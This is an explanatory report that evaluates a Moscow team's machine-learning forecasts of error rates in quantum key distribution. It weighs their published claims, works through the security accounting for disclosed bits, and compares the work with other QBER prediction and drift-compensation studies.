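Neither live experiment included a simple forecast based on the previous frame's QBER or on the syndrome. Comparing the machine learning predictions with such forecasts would show whether the improvement requires machine learning.

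### The published claims

In the abstract, Nigmatullin and colleagues claim significant improvements in error correction efficiency "particularly under challenging conditions like system calibration drifts and non-stationary signal behavior". The experiment with the hybrid found a statistically significant improvement, but it was small, at 1.4%, and readers may take "significant" to mean large. The retraining experiment found neither a statistically significant improvement nor a large one.

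The slides contain no separate results for periods of drift or changing error rates, and each score in the table covers all the test data. Nigmatullin and colleagues note that exponential smoothing has high errors when the typical QBER is changing, so those periods offer the most room for improvement. But the loss of accuracy in unfamiliar conditions is some evidence against the claim about challenging conditions. That claim may be based on results in the full article.

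They also describe "faster and more robust key generation, with reduced information disclosure". The lower f_EC in the experiment with the hybrid is direct evidence of reduced disclosure, but neither the slides nor the abstract contains a measurement of speed or robustness.

NUST MISIS claims that the additional measurements enable the model "to quickly adapt to unexpected changes". This is plausible, since decoy pulses can reveal a jump in the error rate before Bob corrects the frame. A test could compare how many frames each method needs to recover after a jump, or what share of jumps it detects in time. Detecting sudden jumps in time was one of the two main aims in the project plan listed by MIEM HSE, but the slides contain no such test. www1.ru repeats the claim and adds no measurements.

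Derkach's statement that the method "has been validated on real experimental data" is better supported. The researchers tested their models on recordings from real devices and then on working transmitters, which is a much stronger test than simulation. They also reported an experiment that showed no gain, although neither the abstract nor the university's announcement mentions it.

Tayduganov calls the error correction mode chosen for each block "optimal", but an average f_EC of 1.349 means the choices were often far from ideal. Chernikova says the algorithm improves "operational stability under non-ideal conditions". The most direct evidence would be a lower frame error rate when the channel is disturbed, but the team has not reported this in the slides or the abstract.

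## Could a wrong prediction weaken the key?

A wrong forecast should shorten the key without making it less secret, as long as Alice and Bob correctly count everything she discloses. That is harder when the amount changes from frame to frame.

Alice and Bob use the forecast QBER only for error correction, to decide how much information to exchange. They use other estimates to limit what Eve may know. According to *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections*, a bad estimate for correction mainly makes correction inefficient or causes it to fail, and a later check catches the failure, whereas a bad estimate of Eve's knowledge leads directly to a key that is not secret.

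### Where a wrong forecast leads

The 2022 system of Borisov and colleagues does not use the forecast in the formula for the length of the secret key, so the forecast's accuracy does not affect the estimate of what Eve learned from the photons.

If the forecast is too low, Alice usually has to disclose more in extra rounds, and privacy amplification has to remove the full amount disclosed. If correction still fails, she and Bob discard the subblock, so none of its bits enter the key and whatever Eve heard about it is useless.

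If the forecast is too high, Alice discloses more than Bob needs. They deduct everything she disclosed from the key's length, so the key is shorter. Eve knows no more about that key than she would have with a correct forecast.

A wrong prediction could weaken the key if Alice and Bob deducted the number of bits it implied rather than the number Alice disclosed. For example, with a forecast of 2% and a true QBER of 3%, they might deduct 4,424 bits when Alice had disclosed 6,081, which could leave the key 1,657 bits too long. Borisov and colleagues' formula avoids this by including the bits from extra rounds in f_EC. But the formula gives an average key length for comparing schemes, and they do not explain how a device calculates the deduction for an individual block.

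### Checking that the keys match

Alice and Bob compare hashes of their corrected keys to catch errors that the decoder missed. Fedorov, Kiktenko and Trushechkin (2017), in *Symmetric blind information reconciliation and hash-function-based verification for quantum key distribution*, describe a method that needs only simple arithmetic. Alice cuts her corrected key into pieces and reads each piece as a number. She picks a random number k, calculates

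x₁ + x₂k + x₃k² + …

and divides the result by a fixed prime number p. The remainder is the hash, which she sends to Bob together with k.

For example, let p be 101, k be 5 and Alice's pieces be 12, 7 and 30. The sum is 12 + 35 + 750 = 797, which leaves a remainder of 90 when divided by 101. If Bob's second piece is 8 instead of 7, his sum is 802 and his remainder is 95, so they know their keys differ. Two different keys of n pieces have the same hash for at most n − 1 values of k, so with three pieces, a wrong key passes with probability at most 2/101.

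Fedorov and colleagues use a prime just below 2⁵⁰, which gives 50-bit hashes. For a block of 256 subblocks of 3,800 bits each, they state that the probability of missing an error is at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Their formula gives about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for these settings, which is still tiny.

Eve hears the hashes, so they count as disclosed information too. To disclose less, Fedorov and colleagues hash the whole block first and check the subblocks separately only if the block's hashes differ. If one subblock in 100,000 still contains errors after correction, this method discloses 83 bits per block on average, compared with 12,800 for a hash of every subblock. Borisov and colleagues verify each frame separately. With 50-bit hashes, that would disclose 2,500 bits per block, or about 0.2% of the block's length.

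If the hashes differ, Alice and Bob can discard the key or correct it again, which doubles the leaked information, according to Mueller, Ribezzo and colleagues (2023) in *Efficient Information Reconciliation for High-Dimensional Quantum Key Distribution*. Fedorov and colleagues discard the affected subblocks.

Different keys rarely have matching hashes, so under any attack it is rare for the keys to differ and still pass this check, which is all a security proof needs. Tupkary, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Security proofs for practical QKD*, warn against the common mistake of concluding that keys with matching hashes are almost always identical. If Eve replaces all of Alice's photons with unrelated ones, Bob has no realistic chance of correcting his key, so if the hashes ever match, they match by luck and the keys still differ.

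The guarantee does not depend on the error-correcting code either. Tupkary and colleagues note that the failure rates of practical codes are usually measured, not proven, and that with a hash check the proof doesn't have to rely on them. The same reasoning applies to a machine learning model, so guaranteeing that wrong keys will almost never pass the check doesn't require proof that the model's forecasts are accurate.

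### When the number of disclosed bits varies

If Alice sends a fixed number of bits during correction, Eve's uncertainty about the key falls by at most that many bits. If correction can take extra rounds, the number of bits depends on how it goes, so the length of the exchange also gives Eve information. For example, if Bob needed three extra rounds, Eve can rule out every pair of keys with which he would have succeeded sooner. Tupkary and colleagues say that many papers nevertheless deduct only the number of bits actually disclosed, without properly justifying this.

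A safe alternative is to set a maximum number of bits that can be sent before correction starts, and always deduct for that maximum. If only Alice sends data and the maximum is λ bits, there are 2 + 4 + … + 2^λ possible messages, fewer than 2^(λ+1), so deducting λ + 1 bits is enough. But the maximum has to be high enough for difficult frames, so Alice and Bob deduct more than necessary from easy ones. With a maximum of 1.4 times the Shannon limit at a QBER of 2%, they would deduct about 5,390 bits from every subblock, even those that needed only 4,424.

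If Alice and Bob always deduct a fixed maximum, a forecast that saves 70 bits on a frame adds nothing to the key. The new models' 1.4% improvement in f_EC produces more key only if Alice and Bob may deduct the actual number, or if better forecasts allow them to lower the maximum.

Many older security proofs cover only keys of a fixed length, which Alice and Bob either produce in full or not at all. But laboratory protocols almost always adjust the key length to the measurements, according to *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026). Newer proofs allow this. The one in *Finite-key security analysis of decoy-state QKD with source and detector imperfections* (2026) also accounts for imperfect equipment and subtracts the bits disclosed during error correction and verification.

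Tupkary and colleagues explain that most current proofs require the public announcements made before error correction to determine the final key length. The Russian scheme does not seem to meet that requirement. It forecasts each subblock's error rate partly from the errors Bob found in earlier subblocks, many of which belong to the same block. The amount Alice will disclose is therefore not yet fixed when correction of the block begins. The new models also use past signal error rates, so they have the same problem.

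Jiang, Yu and Wang (2026) prove in *The finite key effect of side-channel-secure quantum key distribution* that Alice and Bob can deduct the actual number of parities Alice sends if they use Cascade with the side-channel-secure protocol, which differs from BB84. The proof works because the positions of the errors and some independent random choices fully determine that number.

They also give a more general condition, a version of the Kraft inequality from information theory. Roughly, each possible exchange counts as some number of bits, n, and the sum of 2^(−n) over all exchanges must not exceed 1. If Alice always sends two bits, there are four possible messages, each contributing 1/4, and the sum is 1. If she may send either one bit or two, the contributions of the six possible messages add up to 2 and the condition fails, because her choice of length also carries information. No known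 source tests whether the Russian scheme's extra rounds meet this condition.

### The overlooked replies in Cascade

Earlier analyses of Cascade got such counts wrong. For every parity Alice sends, Bob sends back his own parity for the same bits. *Using Cascade in Quantum Key Distribution* (Tupkary and Lütkenhaus, 2023) pointed out that those analyses had counted only Alice's messages. Bob's key is correlated with Alice's, so his replies can reveal more about her key to Eve.

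Counting both Alice's and Bob's messages would be safe but would double the number of bits subtracted from the key for error correction. Tupkary and Lütkenhaus subtract fewer bits by assuming that Eve hears Alice's parities and also learns the position of every error. She could then work out Bob's replies, so a key that is safe under this assumption is also safe with Cascade. In many practical situations the key rate is the same as in the older calculations, because the error positions give Eve no new information. In others, the correct rate is lower. *Demystifying the Information Reconciliation Protocol Cascade* (2014) had concluded that Bob's replies need not be counted for BB84, which is right for the ideal protocol but not for every real one.

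During extra rounds in the Russian scheme, Bob reports only that decoding has failed and sends no parities. The flaw therefore does not carry over directly, but a complete proof still has to account for his reports. Tighe, Brumpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Manipulate-and-Observe Attack on Quantum Key Distribution* that key exchange and error correction need a joint security proof, although their results concern the key before privacy amplification.

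### Could Eve spoil the forecast on purpose?

Eve can disturb the fibre, so she can influence every error rate and detection rate the models use and could make the forecasts worse. Alice and Bob would then get shorter keys and discard more subblocks. But Eve could do more damage by cutting the fibre, which would stop key generation, and neither action would tell her the key.

Tupkary and colleagues make the general point that assumptions about how a channel normally behaves affect how much key a system is expected to produce, but not whether the key is secure. A model trained on past recordings is in effect such an assumption.

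The argument fails if Alice and Bob deduct a typical amount instead of a safe one. If they used an average f_EC measured in quiet conditions, they could deduct too little when Eve had made the forecasts worst. Security proofs also assume that the software processing the key is trustworthy. In the first live experiment, the hybrid ran as a separate service, which need not be a risk if the service only returns a forecast and the error correction software counts the disclosed bits itself.

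All of this follows from general security theory. No known source examines what happens if Eve manipulates the forecast. Borisov and colleagues do not address it, and neither the 2024 slides nor the journal abstract covers it for the new models.

### "Slower and more vulnerable"

In the NUST MISIS announcement, Tayduganov says that the more auxiliary information the exchange requires, "the slower and more vulnerable the process becomes". In the team's scheme, disclosing more information often takes longer, because extra rounds need more messages and more decoding. This is not a general rule, since Cascade discloses less than LDPC codes yet needs hundreds of messages per frame.

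"Slower and less productive" would have been a better description than "vulnerable". The corrected key is vulnerable before privacy amplification, since Eve knows more about it if Alice has disclosed more. The final key is shorter but no easier to guess, as long as Alice and Bob deduct enough bits to account for the disclosure. If the disclosure leaves no secret bits, they get no key.

### "Cannot go undetected"

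NUST MISIS also writes that any attempt at interception changes the quantum state and "cannot go undetected". Even with ideal devices, only large-scale interception is almost certain to be detected, and a very small chance of missing it remains. If Eve keeps all of Alice's photons and sends Bob random ones, about half of his bits will be wrong. If Alice and Bob then compare 100 test bits and accept an error rate of up to 11%, her chance of passing the test is below one in ten trillion, according to a bound given by Tupkary and colleagues.

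If an eavesdropper measures only a few photons, the extra errors look like ordinary noise. The key is still safe because Alice and Bob do not need to detect her to decide how much to shorten it.

Even this protection depends on the equipment behaving as the proof assumes. *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* lists six assumptions, including isolated laboratories, good random numbers and an authenticated public channel. The one specific to QKD is that the devices prepare and measure the light as specified. Real devices deviate from this, and researchers have extracted complete keys from commercial systems by exploiting detector behaviour that the proofs did not cover.

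Manufacturers and researchers are still working to close such loopholes. In August 2026, the Russian laboratory SFB Lab and Moscow State University presented a new protection against one attack on detectors (CNews, *Разработан способ защиты систем квантового распределения ключей от атаки ослепления детекторов*, 2026). Better error forecasts do not close these loopholes, because the models use the error and detection rates that the equipment reports. If an attack leaves those rates looking normal, the forecast will too.

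## How does this work compare with other attempts to reduce or predict errors in quantum key distribution?

In the NUST MISIS announcement, Derkach says that researchers test most published approaches only in simulation, where they can achieve "formally high performance" before anyone tries them on real data. The claim is plausible, but no known source gives a count to confirm it. According to the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Enhancing Quantum Key Distribution*, much of the field's training data comes from simulations. Researchers who predict error rates or key rates often train their models on large, numerically calculated data sets.

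The table compares three studies from 2024 with the Moscow team's work. Two of the three used measurements from commercial devices, but neither tried to forecast the next QBER.

| Study | What the model predicts | Data | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with Cascade (Qatar) | QBER and final key length | simulated | neural network | "over 99%" accuracy |
| Network in Poland | current secret key rate | measured on five deployed links | neural network | average error of 47 and 68 bits per second on two links left out of training |
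| Link faults (Athens) | type of fault | measured, with faults created in a laboratory | gradient boosting and neural network | 95% accuracy |
| Moscow team | QBER of the next frame | measured, plus live tests | gradient boosting added to smoothing | R² of 0.63 |

Derkach's claim is weaker if it also covers methods without machine learning, because Kiktenko, Malyshev and colleagues tested their forecasts on data from real devices, as did Mueller and colleagues.

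### A simulated test with "99% accuracy"

The study from Qatar fits Derkach's description well. In *Towards Scalable Quantum Key Distribution* (2024), Al-Mohammed, Al-Kuwari and colleagues simulated a million attempts to generate a key, at data rates from 1 kilobit to 156 megabits per second. For each attempt, they recorded the number of photons sent, the QBER and the length of the final key. They then used the data for an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. They trained it on 80% of the attempts and tested it on the other 20%.

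They report predicting the QBER with more than 99% accuracy, defined as the number of correct predictions divided by the total. A predicted error rate almost never matches the true one exactly, so "correct" has to mean within some tolerance, which they do not state. They also give a mean squared error of "17%", which is hard to interpret. If it means 0.17 with the QBER in percentage points, the typical error is about 0.41 points, nearly the same as the Moscow hybrid's. If the QBER is instead expressed as a fraction, the typical error is 41 points, which would make the predictions useless.

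Simulated data also make the task easier. A simulator calculates each QBER from fixed rules, and a neural network can learn those rules from a million examples. On a real device, a detector can fail or the fibre can move in ways the simulator's rules don't cover.

The way Al-Mohammed and colleagues describe using their model has a more basic problem. Alice feeds her sifted key into the autoencoder to predict the QBER, but errors are differences between her key and Bob's, and her random bits alone contain practically no information about them. She then sends the compressed key to Bob, who uses it to reconstruct the sifted data. If Eve can read this message, Alice and Bob have to count it as disclosed information.

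The claimed gain in speed is also doubtful. Al-Mohammed and colleagues state that at 156 megabits per second, the traditional method takes more than four days and the autoencoder about 4.5 seconds. They simulated how long each step of the traditional method would take, because the calculation for this much data exceeded the limits of their software. Real implementations of Cascade are much faster, including the one in *High performance reconciliation for practical quantum key distribution*, which they cite.

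Even a very accurate forecast would help Cascade less than it helps LDPC codes, because Cascade is less sensitive to a wrong estimate.

### Tests on measured data

The Polish network runs from Poznań to Sochaczew and uses devices made by ID Quantique. Haiden's 2024 bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Development and Justification of a Physical Layer Model Based on Monitoring Data*, analysed more than a week of recordings from the network's five links, whose endpoints are 42 to 57 km apart in a straight line. The devices appear to use the coherent one-way protocol, which encodes each bit in the timing of light pulses.

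Haiden's neural network estimates the current secret key rate from the QBER, earlier key rates and the visibility, a measure of how clearly light pulses interfere. The network needs the QBER as an input, so it does not solve Alice's problem of choosing a code before error correction. Haiden left forecasts of future key rates to later research.

On link 1, the network's average prediction error was 55 bits per second when it used only the QBER and visibility. Adding key rates from the previous half hour reduced it to 44. Adding the laser power made no difference. Recent history helped, as it does in the Moscow team's forecasts, but how much it helped depended on the link. The correlation between the key rate and its value ten minutes earlier was 0.90 on link 1 and only 0.25 on link 2 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). On link 2, the QBER and the key rate were also practically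 uncorrelated, although more errors normally mean less key.

Because links vary so much, a model trained on one may do badly on another, and Haiden tested this. A network trained on links 1 and 2 was wrong by an average of 332 bits per second on link 4, where the signal loss was outside the range of the training data. When the training data included link 4, the average error there fell to 24 bits per second. The final version, trained on links 1, 2 and 4, did much better on the two remaining links, whose losses were within the range of its training data.

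In the Athens study, *Real-time diagnostics on a QKD link via QBER Time Series Analysis*, Maragkopoulos, Mandilara and colleagues (2024) created the unusual conditions themselves. They connected two Toshiba terminals in a laboratory and bent the fibre into small loops so that 20%, 46% or 67% of the photons escaped. In other runs, they added ordinary laser light to the fibre, as happens when a QKD link shares it with conventional data traffic.

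Their model takes ten successive values of the QBER and the secret key rate and calculates more than 1,500 statistics from them, including averages and ARIMA coefficients. Gradient boosting selects the 50 most informative, and a neural network uses these to classify the link into one of nine conditions. The model diagnoses faults rather than forecasting them, so an operator can use it to find out why a link is performing badly, but only after the fault has affected the key.

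The model identified the condition correctly in 95% of cases, but it recognised only 27% of the cases with one added laser. Those cases made up 3% of the test data, so missing most of them reduced the overall accuracy by only about 2.4 percentage points. Maragkopoulos and colleagues think the model struggled because they had grouped several laser powers into one class. Rare events can likewise have little effect on an average when most of a QBER recording is stable.

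They also compared the full model with gradient boosting alone. The full model's F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model, averaged 0.89 across the nine conditions, compared with 0.86 for gradient boosting. A neural network therefore helped slightly here, while the Moscow team's best models were tree-based, but the results don't conflict because the tasks and data are different.

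Maragkopoulos and colleagues always tested on the last 20% of a recording. A random split would have let the model train on measurements taken after some of the ones it had to classify, which can make results look better than they are. In their slides, Nigmatullin and colleagues do not state how they separated training frames from test frames. Neighbouring frames have similar QBERs, so a random split could have inflated their scores. The live experiments avoid this problem because the models forecast frames that did not yet exist during training.

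### Why "99% accuracy" and an R² of 0.63 are not comparable

Accuracy is the share of predictions that fall within a tolerance, while R² measures how much better a model does than always predicting the average. A model can score very well on one and very badly on the other.

| | Steady device | Changeable device |
|---|---|---|
| True QBER | between 2.0% and 2.2%, average 2.1% | spread evenly from 1% to 8% |
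| Model's predictions | always 2.1% | always wrong by 0.5 points |
| Accuracy, with a tolerance of 0.1 points | 100% | 0% |
| R² | 0 | 0.94 |

The model for the steady device is "100% accurate" even though it has learned only the average error rate. The model for the changeable device tracks every large change in the error rate, but its predictions are always off by more than 0.1 points.

R² also depends on how much the QBER varies in the test data. The Moscow hybrid's R² of 0.63 would rise to 0.95 if it made errors of the same size on the changeable device in the table. An R² of 0.63 does not mean that 63% of the forecasts are right.

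Even two R² values may not be comparable if the models predict different things. *Machine Learning Techniques for Enhancing Quantum Key Distribution* lists a model by Yi and colleagues with an R² of 0.995. The model predicts the best pulse settings for a QKD system, which a computer can calculate from the system's properties. Nobody can calculate the next frame's QBER this way, because it depends partly on chance and on disturbances that have not happened yet.

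A fair comparison would run the autoencoder and the hybrid on the same recordings, give both models the same information, available at the same moment, and report their errors in percentage points.

### Preventing errors from polarisation drift

Reducing errors yields more secret key than predicting them better. In the ideal case, lowering the QBER from 3% to 2% raises the secret share of the sifted key from 61% to 72%, which is about 17% more key. At a QBER of 3%, the hybrid's better forecasts would add about 0.7%.

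A polarisation controller in Bob's receiver can reverse the polarisation drift that the fibre causes, but only if the amount and direction of the rotation needed are known. *Polarization drift compensation using supervised and reinforcement learning*, by Kupriyanov, Kagramanyan and Rudavin, addresses this problem using a QRate QKD-312 system.

They start with a formula for correcting polarisation drift. Physicists represent polarisation states as points on a sphere, so the drift amounts to a rotation of the sphere. The system measures the current QBER, then makes a small test rotation about each of three axes, measuring the QBER again each time. From these four error rates, the formula gives the axis and angle of the rotation that should undo the drift.

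The team used this formula to generate examples for supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. They trained a multilayer perceptron on these examples to turn the measured QBERs into commands for the controller. Because the perceptron imitates the formula, there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate than the formula.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Kupriyanov and colleagues trained a second perceptron this way in a simulation of the controller, then continued training it on the real system. They report in their slides that this method was not more accurate than supervised learning.

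Reinforcement learning may still save work. In *Polarization Drift Compensation for Quantum Key Distribution Using Machine Learning*, Kupriyanov, Rudavin and colleagues (2025) explain that the other methods require the controller's parameters, while the reinforcement learning model learns them from experience, so nobody has to calibrate the controller first. The model can also learn to allow for detector imperfections that the formula leaves out.

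Kupriyanov and colleagues report that the model brought the QBER to 10% in ten steps. That is only just below the 11% limit, and even with ideal error correction only 6% of the key would remain secret. QRate's devices had far lower error rates in the 2022 tests, so a working system would need further adjustment to reach its normal level. The researchers do not say in their abstract whether the model can do this.

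This project is also a useful test of Derkach's distinction because Derkach co-authored it. The team trained its models in simulation but then tried them on real equipment, so using simulated training data does not necessarily mean that a method was tested "only in simulations".

Other teams have tried to prevent errors by predicting drift. The survey describes a system that encodes bits in the phase of light and normally has to stop sending key to recalibrate. An LSTM network that predicted the phase drift raised the share of time available for sending key from 50% to 83%, with no increase in the QBER. This two-thirds increase in transmission time is much larger than the gain the Moscow team measured from better error forecasts.

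### A separate error rate for each bit and detector

Another group at HSE improved error correction without machine learning, by measuring which bits go wrong most often. Morozov, Elezov and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Error Correction Procedures to the Time-Bin Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, used a system that encodes each bit in a photon's arrival time. They sent only zeros through more than 200 km of fibre for about a day, then only ones for another day, and counted the errors at each of Bob's two detectors.

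| Bit sent | Error rate at detector 1 | Error rate at detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35% | 2.23% |
| 1 | 0.93% | 0.91% |

Errors were about two and a half times as common for zeros as for ones, while the choice of detector made little difference. The researchers suggest that imperfectly shaped pulses from the transmitter could explain the gap between zeros and ones.

An ordinary LDPC decoder ignores this pattern and gives every bit the same starting odds. With the average QBER of 1.6%, the logarithm of the odds that a bit is right is 4.12. But when Bob's detector 1 registers a 1, the chance that it is really a flipped 0 is about 2.3%, while the chance of an error when it registers a 0 is only about 0.9%. The decoder can therefore start with 3.74 for the ones and 4.65 for the zeros, so that it more readily flips the less reliable bits. Bob does the few extra calculations once, before decoding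 begins.

Morozov and colleagues measured the error rates on real hardware but tested the new decoder in simulation. At low error rates, it reduced the frame error rate by a factor of up to 2.7 compared with the ordinary decoder. The improvement was smallest when the separate rates were close to their average, because the ordinary decoder's assumption was nearly correct in that case. The new decoder took no longer than the ordinary one.

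They also simulated Cascade, limiting it to disclosing no more bits than the LDPC code. Cascade failed more often than the new decoder at low error rates, but less often once the average QBER reached about 2.7%.

The simulated frames had 528 bits, compared with 32,000 in the Moscow system, and the code disclosed 176 bits per frame. At an average QBER of 1.6%, that is about 2.8 times the Shannon limit, so the result may not carry over to long frames with an f_EC close to 1.3.

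The method also needs four error rates instead of one, and they can change while the system is running. If Alice and Bob estimate them by revealing part of the key, they have to reveal four times as many bits. Morozov and colleagues leave estimating the rates from syndromes to future research. The Moscow models would not provide the four rates either, because they forecast only the overall QBER of the signal pulses, which helps Alice decide how much to disclose. The method uses the separate rates to help Bob make better use of what she has disclosed.

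### Lightweight models and common benchmarks

*Machine Learning Techniques for Enhancing Quantum Key Distribution*, published in March 2026, ends with a list of what the field still needs, including models light enough to run in real time on limited hardware, tests with experimental data from many kinds of links, and models that keep working when conditions change. The list also includes shared data sets and standard measures, because researchers currently evaluate their models in too many different ways to compare them.

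The survey's summary of the autoencoder study illustrates the last problem. It repeats the figure of more than 99% but omits the tolerance and the fact that the data were simulated, although Saif Al-Kuwari helped write both papers.

The Moscow work includes live tests, so it meets the request for experimental data better than most of the prediction studies in the survey. But Nigmatullin and colleagues report no tests on another manufacturer's equipment or on a satellite or free-space link, so there is no evidence that the models would work in those settings.

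The models also appear to be light, although Nigmatullin and colleagues give no running times or memory use in their abstract or slides.

Generalisation is the work's weakest point, because the hybrid lost accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. The team switched to retraining during operation, which resembles the continual learning the survey recommends, but this brought no significant gain.

The team scored eight models with the same four measures, which is a good start towards a benchmark. However, the slides and abstract do not identify the recordings, so other researchers cannot tell which frames they would need for a direct comparison. The data set from the 2025 AIDAO contest, in which every contestant had the same task, is the closest thing to a common benchmark, but there are no known published results for the hybrid on it.
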